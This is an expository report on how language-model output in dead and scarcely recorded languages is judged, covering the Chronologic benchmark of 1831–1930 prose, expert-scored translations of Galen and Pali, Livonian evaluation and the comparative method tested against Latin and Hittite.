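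A dead language's record is also finite. *An Assessment of Word Separation Practices in Old Irish Text Resources* (Doyle and McCrae, 2025) points out that native speakers will never write any more Old Irish, the Irish of roughly the seventh to ninth centuries. Most of the surviving text in manuscripts of the period is glosses, which are short notes on Latin texts. The three main collections hold about 15,400 glosses, some only a word long. Many longer texts survive in later copies, but the copyists often modernised or garbled them. Lost material occasionally turns up, such as the 62 wax cylinders of Ainu speech from around 1903 that researchers rediscovered in Poland.

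Turning manuscripts into an answer key also requires decisions. Old Irish scribes ran words together, and modern databases split them in different places. One database adds dots and empty placeholders that aren't in the manuscripts, so joining its pieces back together produces gibberish. A program could analyse a phrase correctly but lose marks because it followed a different editor's conventions. Doyle and McCrae propose a common method that changes only the spaces in the manuscript text.

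Because the record can't grow, teaching and testing have to draw on the same limited material. Held-out evidence is genuine material that testers keep from a system or scholar and later use to check their work. Once a model has trained on a page, it may succeed on that page from memory, and a dead language may have no fresh page to replace it.

### How Chronologic works

Far more writing survives in English from 1831 to 1930 than in Myaamia or Old Irish, so it is a good test of what an answer key can do under favourable conditions. For Chronologic, their test of period writing, Underwood and colleagues picked books at random from a large collection of library scans and rejected famous authors. They then added authors that the random selection might miss, such as a formerly enslaved man and writers whose English-language books came out in Bombay, Peking and Tokyo.

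The 866 questions fall into three groups. In 359, the model fills in a missing phrase, clause or opening sentence. In another 273, it writes a short passage or a line of dialogue. The remaining 234 test knowledge and inference, including whether a model can decline a question that nobody at the time could have answered. For example, a model asked to write about the advantages of the ferrite rod antenna from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio handbook should reply that it has insufficient information, because that antenna didn't exist until the 1940s.

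Each question describes the writer, and that description can change which answer is right. One question asks how an Indian nationalist historian in 1922 would have seen the British politician Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. The genuine answer credits Indians themselves. One of the wrong answers, or distractors, is an equally genuine passage from a colonial government report of 1882 that credits Macaulay. The descriptions do affect the result, since GPT-5.4 scored 6 to 14 points lower when the researchers deliberately gave it the wrong ones.

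A model might do well simply because it has read the books. To test for this, Underwood and colleagues took passages from 16 of the books, blanked out about 60 names too obscure to guess, and asked four models to fill them in. All 240 attempts failed. The team then used a multiple-choice version to detect weaker memorization, and found no link between how well models guessed a book's names and how well they answered the test questions based on that book. These results suggest that the four models weren't relying on memory of the books, but GPT-6 Astra was not one of the models tested.

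### Scoring an answer that no one can mark

Style is the easier part to automate. Underwood's team trained a classifier on 66,000 passages from 4,325 texts to estimate when a passage was written. Because it often misdates even genuine prose, they rank each answer against genuine passages of similar date and length. If a model's prose were just like genuine prose, its answers would spread evenly through these rankings, and the "date fidelity" score measures how close they come to that even spread. The team computes a "human authenticity" score in the same way, using a second classifier trained to separate genuine period prose from machine imitations. Myaamia could never supply this much training material because its record consists largely of word lists.

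The team uses Claude models to judge content. On 520 fairly clear-cut questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the model's answer with a genuine one, both unlabelled, and the model passes if its answer is at least as good. In trials with known answers, the judge accepted a wrong answer 2.7 per cent of the time and rejected a right one about 4.2 per cent of the time.

The other 346 questions, including all those that ask for a passage or dialogue, are too subtle to grade as pass or fail. For these, Claude Sonnet 5 compares the answer with every genuine answer and distractor for that question twice, reversing the order the second time. It has a list of reasons for rejecting answers and a genuine answer as a guide.

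A Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians, turns the wins and losses into a scale, much as chess ratings do. Each answer i has a strength, θᵢ, and

**P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))**

Suppose answer A beats B three times out of four, and B beats C equally often. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a difference in strength of about 1.1, so A is about 2.2 above C. That difference corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so A should beat C nine times out of ten, even if the judge never compared them.

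One of the real questions is what a US Army engineer of 1861 would have said about whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bore guns in coastal forts. Two passages from the engineer's treatise have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, compared with 1.34 for an imitation by Claude Opus 5 and −1.61 for one by Gemini 3.6 Flash. Genuine military texts from 1873 and 1864 rank last because they fit other settings. The formula gives the weaker passage from the treatise only a 51 or 52 per cent chance of beating the Claude imitation.

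GPT-4o's answer lost to both imitations and received a strength of −1.65. The judge gave no reasons, but a possible one is that GPT-4o wrote that the two kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". An engineer in 1861 is unlikely to have been so sure of how rifled guns would develop.

When every genuine answer beats every distractor, the comparisons alone would make the gap between the two groups infinite, so the researchers add a statistical assumption that keeps it finite. The order of the answers is therefore more reliable than the distances between them.

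To turn strengths into marks, the team used 80 questions with more than one genuine answer. They held one genuine answer back, scored it as if a model had written it, and fitted a curve that converts strength into the probability that an answer is acceptable. They then set the curve so that an answer as strong as the average genuine one gets a probability of 0.90. Without this step, such an answer would have got between 0.33 and 0.65.

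They chose 0.90 to make these questions comparable with the rest of the test, and that choice greatly affects the marks. GPT-4o's answer about the guns got 0.16, but would have got about 0.02 with a curve of the same steepness fixed at 0.50. A generation score of 70 should therefore be compared with the average of about 90 for genuine writing. It doesn't mean that 70 per cent of a model's passages would have fooled someone in 1861.

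### What the models got right

The table gives results for a selection of models writing freely. The first three columns measure content.

| Model | Filling gaps | Generation | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
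| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 | 27.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |

Models now answer nearly all of the knowledge questions correctly. Scores on the generation task rose from 26.0 with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 71.7 with GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. That is fast progress on a task that AI companies probably weren't aiming at, though GPT-6 Astra did no better than GPT-5.6.

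GPT-6 Astra's two style scores measure different things, so it can match the vocabulary and phrasing of a given decade almost perfectly and still be recognisable as a machine. Underwood and colleagues advise against giving the authenticity score much weight because fine-tuning (extra training, here on 340 examples from period texts) raises it so easily. Their fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 88.4 for authenticity, but its score for filling gaps fell by more than 26 points.

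The researchers read the answers and found that models exaggerate the features that make prose seem old. In their imitations of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where no novelist of the time would have used them, and women are excessively pious. A reader who knows the period mainly from costume dramas might find this more convincing than the genuine text. Reasoning models can often detect the problem themselves, since they usually chose the genuine text over their own weak answers.

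### Who checks the judge

Six human readers checked the ranking on the difficult questions. For each of 90 pairs of answers, two readers each chose the better one. The readers agreed with each other 66.7 per cent of the time and with the automatic scoring 68.9 per cent of the time. Low agreement was expected because the team had deliberately included many close pairs. The result suggests that the scoring is about as good as another human reader, but it can't show that the scoring is better, because the readers are the standard.

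Readers also find the task hard. For *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025), three experts judged whether single passages could plausibly date from 1914. They agreed 79.4 per cent of the time, but much of that was chance, because they called most passages plausible. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.55, where 1 is perfect. The experts often had to look things up. In a later round, experts picked the genuine passage out of four 56 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

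When one model's generation score in Chronologic is 10 points higher than another's, readers will prefer its answer about 55 per cent of the time. If the same rate held for genuine writing, which nobody tested, readers would prefer a genuine passage to GPT-5.6's only about 59 per cent of the time. The answer key lets the test detect differences that most readers would miss.

Anthropic's models do all the judging of content. Underwood and colleagues include no Anthropic models in their results, and accept that they would have to validate a different judge before ranking any. This avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but the judge and the models it marks could still share blind spots. If Claude and GPT-6 Astra both learned the same false idea of how a Victorian clergyman talked, Claude might mark GPT-6 Astra's mistake as correct. Giving the judge a genuine answer for every question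 limits this risk.

The key also has the biases of its sources. Most are published writing, so they overrepresent the educated and well-off. Two-thirds of the questions come from the last 50 years of the century. A model could score 100 and still fail to reproduce how a farm labourer talked in 1850. The missionary dictionaries of Myaamia are biased towards what Jesuits wanted to know.

### Models trained only on old text

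A modern model asked to write as if it were 1913 has already been trained on text about the First World War. Some researchers therefore train models from scratch on old text. Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913.

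Keeping later knowledge out is hard. Talkie can name the US president of 1936. Knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into TypewriterLM. Luo and colleagues traced both leaks to long-running serials that the library had catalogued under the year they began. Teaching a model to answer questions can also let in modern language, because developers usually train it on answers by modern people or modern models. TypewriterLM's team allowed only answers made from the words of an old source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "thou".

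To look for leaks, they asked the models about historical events from 1700 to 2025. The version of TypewriterLM with the most question-and-answer training gave the correct year and real detail for 6.2 per cent of events before its cutoff and 0.1 per cent of those after it. For Talkie, the figures were 34.5 per cent and zero. A low figure for later events is evidence against leaks only if the model knows a reasonable amount about earlier ones. TimeCapsuleLLM, a smaller model of London English, leaked nothing, but it also couldn't answer any questions about its own period.

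How good these models look depends on the scoring method. Underwood and colleagues used two. In free writing, the model composes an answer. In likelihood scoring, the researchers instead measure the probability the model assigns to the genuine answer compared with the distractors. This requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies such as OpenAI mostly don't share.

By likelihood, the basic version of Talkie led the field. It gave the genuine answer the highest probability on 39.5 per cent of the gap-filling questions, against 10.8 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B, a modern model more than five times its size. In free writing, Qwen scored 19.1 on those questions, and even the version of Talkie trained to follow instructions scored only 6.3. (On generation, Talkie stayed ahead, by 32.9 to 20.2.)

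This is because the methods test different abilities. An 1888 medical textbook states that "the real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke". A modern model would more likely write that the primary driver of blood flow is the heart's contraction. It may understand both sentences, but it assigns the modern wording a higher probability, so it can do worse than chance when the distractors sound modern. When it writes freely, it needs to produce only one suitable answer, and it can follow the instructions and, if it is a reasoning model, revise its first idea. Talkie tends to favor the right wording but often can't follow the question.

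Luo and colleagues found that style had the same effect on a modern test of common sense. When they rewrote its questions in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 per cent.

The memorisation test didn't include Talkie, so its lead could also come partly from having read the answers. One comparison suggests that memory isn't the main explanation. Underwood's team gave a small modern model, Qwen 2.5 7B, extra training on 119 old books that weren't in the test. Its gap-filling score, measured by likelihood, rose from 8.6 to 36.2, close to Talkie's. On generation it reached only 14.9 against Talkie's 24.9, so memory could still explain some of that difference. TypewriterLM would need a similar check before taking the test, because almost 98 per cent of its training text comes from Institutional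 Books, the collection of library scans from which Chronologic's random selection came.

In a substitute judge, accurate probabilities for old prose matter more than the ability to write it, because a model with accurate probabilities could assess a passage someone else wrote. A model that can compose one good answer may not be able to do that. Underwood and colleagues think none of the models they tested is accurate enough to judge passages this way yet.

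## Scholars who learned the language from the records

People can also learn a dead language from its records, and universities have trained them to do it for centuries. A philologist of Ancient Greek can read a page by Galen, a second-century physician, and notice at once that a translator has confused the doctor with the patient. That makes the philologist a competent judge of many translations. But neither the philologist nor their teachers ever met anyone who grew up speaking Galen's Greek. Everything they know about it comes from texts, dictionaries, grammars and each other. In this report, "derived expertise" means competence of this kind.

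A judge with derived expertise adds most where the record is large. Someone who has read thousands of pages of Greek has seen a common verb in hundreds of contexts, and can apply that experience to a sentence no dictionary quotes. They may also know how ancient physicians dressed a wound, or which letters copyists often confused. They have much less to add when a word survives in only one or two places. The dictionary's editor had to guess its meaning from those same places, so a scholar who agrees with the dictionary may only be repeating the guess. A useful test is whether the scholar would notice if the entry were wrong.

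Translations into ancient Greek are also much harder to judge than translations out of it. The judge of an English translation has a genuine Greek text to work from and knows English from life, while the judge of newly written Greek has to decide whether an ancient speaker would have put it that way. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) covers Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia that its researchers knew only from a grammar book. The paper states that they couldn't assess translations into Kalamang without a speaker on the team.

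Language models can now look things up too, so a scholar whose only advantage is a dictionary adds nothing to a good model that has the same one. In *Hire a Linguist!*, Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the aids that linguists use with an unfamiliar language, including a dictionary and a grammar. Its average score over ten translation directions rose from 0.5 to 10.5 out of 100 on a version of BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. That is still poor, but GPT-4 is an old model.

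### Three models translate Galen

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues had specialists mark 60 machine translations of Galen, who wrote about a tenth of surviving Greek literature from before 350 CE. The researchers took ten passages of roughly 220 words from each of two works. *On Mixtures* sets out his theory of the qualities that make up living bodies, and has two recent English translations. *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds* is a huge book of recipes, mostly for wound plasters, and has never appeared in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translated all 20 passages, though stronger models have come out since.

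The markers didn't know which model had written which translation. At least two experts tagged the errors in each one, then met and discussed their differences until they agreed on the type and severity of every error. A minor error costs 1 penalty point, a major one 5 and a critical one 25:

**Score = 100 − 100 × (minor + 5 × major + 25 × critical) / number of words**

Suppose a 200-word passage has three minor errors, one major and one critical. The penalty is 3 + 5 + 25 = 33 points, or 16.5 per hundred words, so the score is 83.5. A score of 95 or more is a high pass, meaning a reader can grasp Galen's main claims. A score from 87 up to 95 is a low pass, meaning the translation gives the gist but may mislead. Anything below 87 is a fail, including this example. The researchers chose these boundaries after looking at the scores, so the pass rates depend partly on that choice.

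If the critical error had been the only mistake, it would have taken off 12.5 points and left a score of 87.5, which is a low pass. In a drug recipe, that one mistake might be the wrong mineral, and a reader who doesn't know Greek couldn't spot it. The researchers therefore also report a stricter rule, under which any critical error means failure.

| | *On Mixtures* | *On the Composition of Drugs* |
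|---|---|---|
| Published English translations | 2 | 0 |
| Average score | 95.2 | 79.9 |
| Critical errors in 30 translations | 5 | 57 |
| Pass rate by score alone | 96.7% | 63.3% |
| Pass rate if any critical error fails | 86.7% | 43.3% |

Of the 57 critical errors in translations of the recipe book, 43 are in two passages that mention many rare ingredients. GPT-5 made 13 of them in one of these passages, and the scoring formula gives that translation about −58, which the researchers report as 0. Gemini scored highest of the three models on that passage (65.8) and lowest on the other (25.2), so choosing a different model wouldn't have reliably helped.

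Without those two passages, the recipe book averages 91.4, less than four points below *On Mixtures*, but its pass rate under the strict rule rises only to 54.2 per cent. The average makes the remaining passages look safer than they are, because a single critical error hardly lowers it. In two of them, all three models made a critical error, yet the passages averaged 86.7 and 89.5.

The team also tried seven automatic measures, which compare a translation with a human one. The best, BERTScore, had a correlation of 0.75 with the experts' scores across all 60 translations. That correlation comes entirely from the recipe book, where quality ranged from perfect to worthless. For *On Mixtures*, where nearly all the translations were good, none of the seven measures tracked the experts' scores. The measures can also miss serious errors. COMET gave the GPT-5 translation with 13 critical errors 73.3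 out of 100, compared with an average of 76.3 for the recipe book.

### Words that nobody can define

On some points the experts had no answer either. Scholars know that *chalkanthos* and *chalkitis* were copper compounds, but not which ones. Other words occur only once or a few times in all of Greek, and may be copying mistakes. The only modern edition of the recipe book dates from 1827 and contains errors. When two experts agree about such a word, they are mostly agreeing on how to handle the uncertainty. They also learned from the same dictionaries, so their agreement is weak evidence about what Galen meant.

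Even the line between known and unknown words is unclear. The paper lists *melanthion*, a plant, among the terms whose ancient and modern meanings may differ, and later among those with an unambiguous English equivalent.

Still, specialists can easily translate many of the words that the models got wrong, such as the Greek for "sage" and "papyrus". Human translators often keep a term like *chalkitis* in its Greek form and add a guess in brackets, and Zainaldin and colleagues suggest instructing models to do the same. This suits *chalkitis*, but if a model did it with the word for sage, the reader would lose a meaning that scholars do know. The model would need information about which words scholars have failed to identify, and more of Galen's text wouldn't supply it.

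The marking also has gaps. The markers scored no human translations, so nobody knows whether a professional would have scored 99 or 93. One marker had also written the reference translations of the recipe book and so already had answers to the hard questions in mind. Because the scores reflect a consensus, they don't show how often the experts disagreed at first.

### Had the models read the answers?

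The models may have done well on *On Mixtures* partly because they were trained on its published translations. BLEU scores provide some evidence for this, as they were 48.6 per cent lower for the recipe book. When the researchers removed the recipe book's three worst passages, the gap in the experts' scores shrank to 2.1 points, but the BLEU scores were still 47.4 per cent lower. So the models' wording for *On Mixtures* resembles the published wording more than quality alone would explain. Part of the BLEU gap is probably an artefact, though, because a translation of *On Mixtures* could match either of two published versions, while the recipe book had only one.

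Other evidence suggests that the models weren't translating from memory. BLEU scores against each published translation ranged from about 13 to 36, whereas copying should give more than 50. The models also did well on the easier parts of the recipe book, which they can't have read in English, though they may have seen the Latin translation printed under the Greek in the 1827 edition. Zainaldin and colleagues conclude that memory probably played some role. A more direct test would be to blank out words in the published translations and see whether the models can restore them, much as Underwood and colleagues did with names for Chronologic.

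### Several right answers in Pali

Pali is the language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures, and respected translators often render the same passage differently. A model that departs from one of them may be wrong, or may have made another defensible choice. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, tried to tell these cases apart. They collected three published English translations of 1,700 passages and had Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate the same passages.

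A program converted every English version into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the three human ones. The researchers then calculated how far each model had strayed:

**Drift = distance of the model's version from the human average / mean distance of the human versions from that average**

A drift of 1 means the model's translation is about as far from the middle as a typical human translation. Of the 6,800 machine translations, 1,203 had a drift above 1.5. Three other models, from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, judged these by majority vote, without being shown which model had written them. The panel rated 865 valid and found minor errors in 169 and major errors in another 169.

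A large drift doesn't always mean a mistake. In one passage, the daughters of Māra, the tempter of Buddhist scripture, promise to capture the Buddha and put him in their father's power. A model's translation had them promise to capture their father instead, and its drift was 2.48. A terse but accurate translation of a monk's reply about begging for alms had a higher drift, 4.67.

Over the whole set, major errors became more common as drift increased. But the per-model figures show that most of the increase came from Grok:

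| Drift | Major errors, all four models | Major errors without Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 7.9% | 5.7% |
| 2.0 to 3.0 | 13.6% | 9.0% |
| Above 3.0 | 51.6% | 7.1% |

Grok wrote 82 of the 124 translations in the last row, and its most common major error was leaving things out. For the other three models, extreme drift was hardly a worse sign than moderate drift, though only 42 of their translations had extreme drift. Drift seems useful for catching a model that leaves out half a passage, but much less useful for finding a better model's rarer mistakes.

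To check the panel, one author with formal training in Pali labelled 300 translations. The panel gave the same label 80 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the 76 per cent expected from a judge that approved everything, because the author had called 227 of the 300 valid. The panel caught 10 of the 15 major errors and about half of all errors.

Metzger and colleagues say they could not feasibly assemble a group of validators with enough expertise in both Pali and English translation. Only one person therefore checked the panel, and nobody knows how often a second expert would have agreed with that person's reading. Other researchers already rely on this check. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), a study of classical texts that used LLM judges in place of philologists, cites the 80 per cent figure as encouraging but notes that the panel missed about half the errors.

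### Fluent Livonian without native speakers

The Galen and Pali experts judged English. For Livonian, a relative of Estonian from the coast of Latvia, people with derived expertise have had to judge the revived language itself. It has no native speakers left, and only about 30 people can communicate in it. Purason, Kuulmets and Fishel built models for Livonian and two related languages (*LLMs for Extremely Low-Resource Finno-Ugric Languages*, 2024). They used fluent speakers as judges for Livonian and native speakers for the other two.

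Volunteers rated how helpful and how natural the models' answers were. The team received six Livonian surveys with 279 graded answers, or 0.58 grades per question, so at least two in five questions got no grade. Võro, a related language with about 100,000 speakers, received 836 graded answers. In a separate check, one fluent Livonian speaker reviewed machine translations of 20 instructions and found 13 from the team's model acceptable, compared with 9 from an existing system, a difference that could easily be luck.

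The Livonian volunteers rated the team's models as more natural than GPT-3.5. They were presumably judging the answers against the Livonian they had learned from books, recordings and each other. Their ratings are good evidence that the models would suit today's speakers, but much weaker evidence that the models match how people in the old fishing villages talked.

In a comparison of human and machine translations, pairs of Livonian judges agreed 67.5 per cent of the time and pairs of Võro judges 42.5 per cent. The Livonian judges may have agreed more often because the Livonian machine translations were easier to tell from human ones, or because the judges had learned the same habits from the same few sources, so their higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean they were more accurate.

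A test on Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia that still has plenty of native speakers, suggests caution about using LLMs as judges when so few people are available. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) had three native speakers rate the quality of the language that several models produced. They gave a YandexGPT model 3.82 out of 5 and GPT-2, a much older type of model, 2.33. The LLM judges put GPT-2 slightly ahead, by 2.66 to 2.56, a disagreement the researchers could discover because they had native speakers to ask.

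### What a count of rare words can tell a reader

Most people who need a translation of Galen can't read Greek, but they can run a program that counts the rare words in the original. Zainaldin and colleagues called a word rare if it occurs fewer than 50 times in a ten-million-word collection of mostly literary Greek. In the two recipe-book passages with disastrous translations, about 40 and 43 per cent of the words were rare, compared with at most 24 per cent in any other passage from either work.

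Across the ten passages of the recipe book, rarity and score had an almost perfect correlation of −0.97. Without the two disasters it was −0.71, which just missed the usual standard for statistical significance with only eight passages left. Rarity separates disasters from other passages very well, but it is less reliable among ordinary passages. Two of these each had 19.3 per cent rare words, but all three models made a critical error in one and none did in the other.

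A flag's usefulness therefore depends on the threshold the reader sets. A threshold of 30 per cent flags only the two disasters, and 11 of the 24 remaining translations from the recipe book contain a critical error. A threshold of 19 per cent flags seven of the ten recipe passages, and 16 of their 21 translations fail under the strict rule. Only five of the 39 unflagged translations from both works fail. The lower threshold works much better, but it was picked with hindsight from 20 passages, and it sends most of the recipe book back to an expert.

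Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tested whether unusual passages are more likely to be mistranslated, using 15,493 Pali passages. A passage scores as more unusual on his index if it has rare words and letter sequences, few stock formulas, and few similar passages elsewhere. Three mid-range models translated every passage, and an estimated 2.9 per cent of the translations had a major error. Flagging the most unusual fifth for checking would catch 48.7 per cent of these errors, compared with 20 per cent for a random fifth. Only 7.1 per cent of the flagged translations would have a major error, compared with about 1.9 per cent of the unflagged ones.

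Asking a strong model worked better. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored translations against the Pali text, without seeing a human translation. Given one translation with a major error and one without, they scored the faulty one lower 97 per cent of the time. But the same three models had also decided which translations contained major errors, using a human translation for comparison. On 500 translations that Metzger labelled himself, they scored the faulty one lower 92 per cent of the time. With judges about as strong as the translators, the figure fell to 79 per cent. So this method needs a judge stronger than the translator, which users of the best available model won't have.

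The human labels also showed that the panel was too strict when it had a human translation to consult. It found 97 per cent of the errors that Metzger found, but he accepted about a third of the translations it called faulty. The panel in the earlier Pali study was too lenient and missed half the errors. Both panels would seem confident to a reader with no Pali, who could not tell which was strict and which was lenient.

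Adding rarity to the strong judges' scores made the ranking slightly worse, so rarity is mainly useful earlier, before anyone has translated a word. It takes almost no effort to calculate, and a library with thousands of untranslated pages could use it to decide which ones to show its few specialists first. A reader with only one page can treat a high count as a good reason to wait for an expert, but a low count doesn't mean one of Galen's recipes is safe to follow.

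## Reconstruction and how it has been tested

Some facts about a language appear in none of its surviving texts. Linguists can often infer them from related languages with the comparative method, which they developed in the nineteenth century. They can use it to work out what sounds an earlier form of a word probably had, but not to judge a whole paragraph.

### How the comparative method works

Cornish, Welsh and Breton descend from a single Celtic language. The words below come from *What happened to Primitive Cornish /ɪ/ when long in closed syllables* (2018) by Ken George, who designed one of the spelling systems for revived Cornish.

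| Meaning | Cornish | Welsh | Breton |
|---|---|---|---|
| world | bys | byd | bed |
| time | prys | pryd | pred |
| length | hys | hyd | hed |
| width | les | lled | led |
| profit | les | lles | les |
| near | nes | nes | nes |
| month | mis | mis | mis |

In the first four rows, the last consonant is *s* in Cornish but *d* in Welsh and Breton. In the last three, it is *s* in all three languages. Cornish uses *les* for both "width" and "profit", but Welsh and Breton have a different word for each. If the ancestor had only had *s*, Welsh and Breton would both have had to change it to *d* in the same words and keep it in the others, for no visible reason. The ancestor much more likely had two consonants, which Cornish merged. The oldest Cornish sources independently support this, since they spell "world" and "time" as *bit* and *prit*, without an *s*. George dates the change to about 1225.

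The vowels show three patterns. "Month" has *i* in all three languages, "width", "profit" and "near" have *e* in all three, and "world", "time" and "length" have *y* in Cornish and Welsh but *e* in Breton. So the ancestor probably had three different vowels in these words. Linguists write the third as /ɪ/, the vowel of English "bit", because a sound between *i* and *e* could easily have become either one.

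Regular correspondences are good evidence that the third vowel existed and was distinct from the other two, but much weaker evidence of how it sounded. They also can't show whether people said "all the world" to mean "everybody", as the French do, or which words were rude.

Borrowed words can look inherited. "Price" is *pris* in Cornish and Welsh and *priz* in Breton, a pattern that looks as regular as the one for "month", but Cornish took the word from English, which had taken it from French. Real correspondences also have exceptions. Welsh has *ai* in *braich* "arm", *gwraig* "wife" and *ysbaid* "interval", while Cornish has *bregh*, *gwreg* and *spys*. Someone who inferred the third Cornish word from the first two would wrongly expect an *e*.

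### Checking the method against Latin

The Romance languages allow a direct check, because plenty of writing survives in Latin, their ancestor.

| | Italian | Spanish | Portuguese | Romanian | Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seven | sette | siete | sete | șapte | septem |
| eight | otto | ocho | oito | opt | octo |
| night | notte | noche | noite | noapte | noctem |

Italian and Romanian each use the same consonants in the middle of "seven" and "eight", but Spanish and Portuguese don't, so the ancestor must have had two different consonant clusters. The one in "seven" was probably *pt*, as in Romanian. The one in "eight" and "night" also ended in *t*, but its first consonant produced the Spanish *ch* and the Portuguese *i*. A *k* would explain both well, and Latin does have *ct*, pronounced *kt*.

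The comparison misses whatever all the daughter languages lost. Nothing in the modern words for "seven" points to the final *m* of *septem*. Latin had a one-word form for "is loved", *amatur*, and no Romance language kept that kind of passive. In everyday speech, *focus*, "hearth", replaced *ignis*, the ordinary Latin word for "fire". A linguist working only from Italian *fuoco* and Spanish *fuego* would reconstruct a real Latin word but give it the wrong meaning, "fire".

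Some apparent errors in reconstructed Latin are faults in the written record used to check it. Spanish *poder* and Italian *potere*, "to be able", point to an ancestor like *potere*, but classical authors wrote *posse*. The modern languages come from everyday speech, in which people evidently said something like *potere*. Roman inscriptions also often omit final *m*, so many speakers had probably stopped pronouncing it.

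Still, reconstructing the ancestor of Romance is a fairly easy test, because everyone who does it already knows Latin and would find that knowledge hard to ignore.

### Saussure's missing sounds

A much harder test began in 1879, when the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure published a book on the vowels of Proto-Indo-European, the unrecorded ancestor of most languages of Europe and many of those of Iran and northern India.

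Many of its roots could appear with the vowel *e* or without it. The Greek root for "leave", for instance, has the forms *leip-* and *lip-*. The root for "stand" seemed to follow a different rule, because it alternated between a long *ā* in *stā-* and a short *a* in *sta-*. Saussure proposed that the rule was the same and that a sound had vanished. If he called the missing sound A, the two roots matched:

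**leip- : lip- = steA- : stA-**

Removing the *e* leaves *i* in one root and A in the other. Later, *e* plus A became long *ā*, and A alone became short *a*. Saussure proposed a second lost sound to explain long *ō*. Other scholars soon argued that these sounds had been consonants. No language known at the time had consonants in the predicted places, and many linguists were unconvinced.

Archaeologists then excavated thousands of clay tablets in Turkey, and in 1915 Bedřich Hrozný showed that their language, Hittite, was Indo-European. In 1927 Jerzy Kuryłowicz pointed out that Hittite had a consonant, written *ḫ*, in many of the places where the theory called for a lost sound. For example, Latin *pāstor*, "shepherd", has a long *ā* where the related Hittite verb *paḫs-*, "protect", has *aḫ*. Similarly, Latin *novāre*, "to renew", corresponds to Hittite *newaḫḫ-*.

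The match was incomplete. The long *ō* of Latin *dōnum*, "gift", should also reflect a lost consonant, but the related Hittite verb *dā-*, "take", has no *ḫ*. Most linguists now reconstruct three such consonants and think that Hittite had already lost some of them in some positions. Hittite supported the existence of these consonants and many of their positions, but it did not establish exactly how they sounded, and linguists still disagree about that.

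Saussure proposed his theory before anyone could read the Hittite tablets, so he couldn't have adjusted it to fit them. As an invented example, suppose a theory names eight places where *ḫ* should occur, and each has a one-in-three chance of being right by luck. The chance of getting all eight right by luck is then about 1 in 6,600. (The real score was less perfect.) Someone who decided where the lost consonants were after reading the tablets could also get all eight right, even if the theory were false. Hittite therefore served as held-out evidence, although nobody had held it out on purpose. The test wasn't entirely blind, because Kuryłowicz chose which words to compare after seeing them.

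### Four versions of Cornish

No later discovery has tested the reconstruction of Cornish the way Hittite texts tested the reconstruction of Proto-Indo-European. The language fell out of community use at the end of the eighteenth century, according to *Orthographies and ideologies in revived Cornish* (Davies-Deacon, 2016), and several hundred people speak it today. Most of the surviving literature is religious drama in Middle Cornish, from roughly the fourteenth to the sixteenth century. Late Cornish, from about 1600 on, left fewer texts, but the Welsh scholar Edward Lhuyd visited in 1700 and recorded the pronunciation in his own phonetic alphabet. Revivalists have disagreed about which period to revive and whether to copy the old spellings or infer the sounds behind them.

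| System | Designer | Period | Principle | "Head" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Cornish (1929) | Robert Morton Nance | Middle | regularise the spellings in the manuscripts | *pen* |
| Kernewek Kemmyn (1986) | Ken George | Middle | work out the sounds, then spell them consistently | *penn* |
| Modern Cornish (late 1980s) | Richard Gendall | Late | follow the last writers of the language | *pedn* |
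| Unified Cornish Revised (mid-1990s) | Nicholas Williams | Middle, mainly sixteenth century | correct Nance's system from the texts | *pen* |

Nance chose Middle Cornish because of its literature and because he thought English had damaged the later language. George suspected that Nance had settled the spelling first and then found a pronunciation to fit it, so George worked out the pronunciation first. The Cornish Language Board, then the main authority, adopted George's system in the late 1980s with only one of its 15 members against. Gendall argued that people were less likely to be wrong about a pronunciation nearer to their own time. But he never settled his own spelling, and his word for "Cornish" changed from *Cornoack* to *Curnoack* to *Kernuack*.

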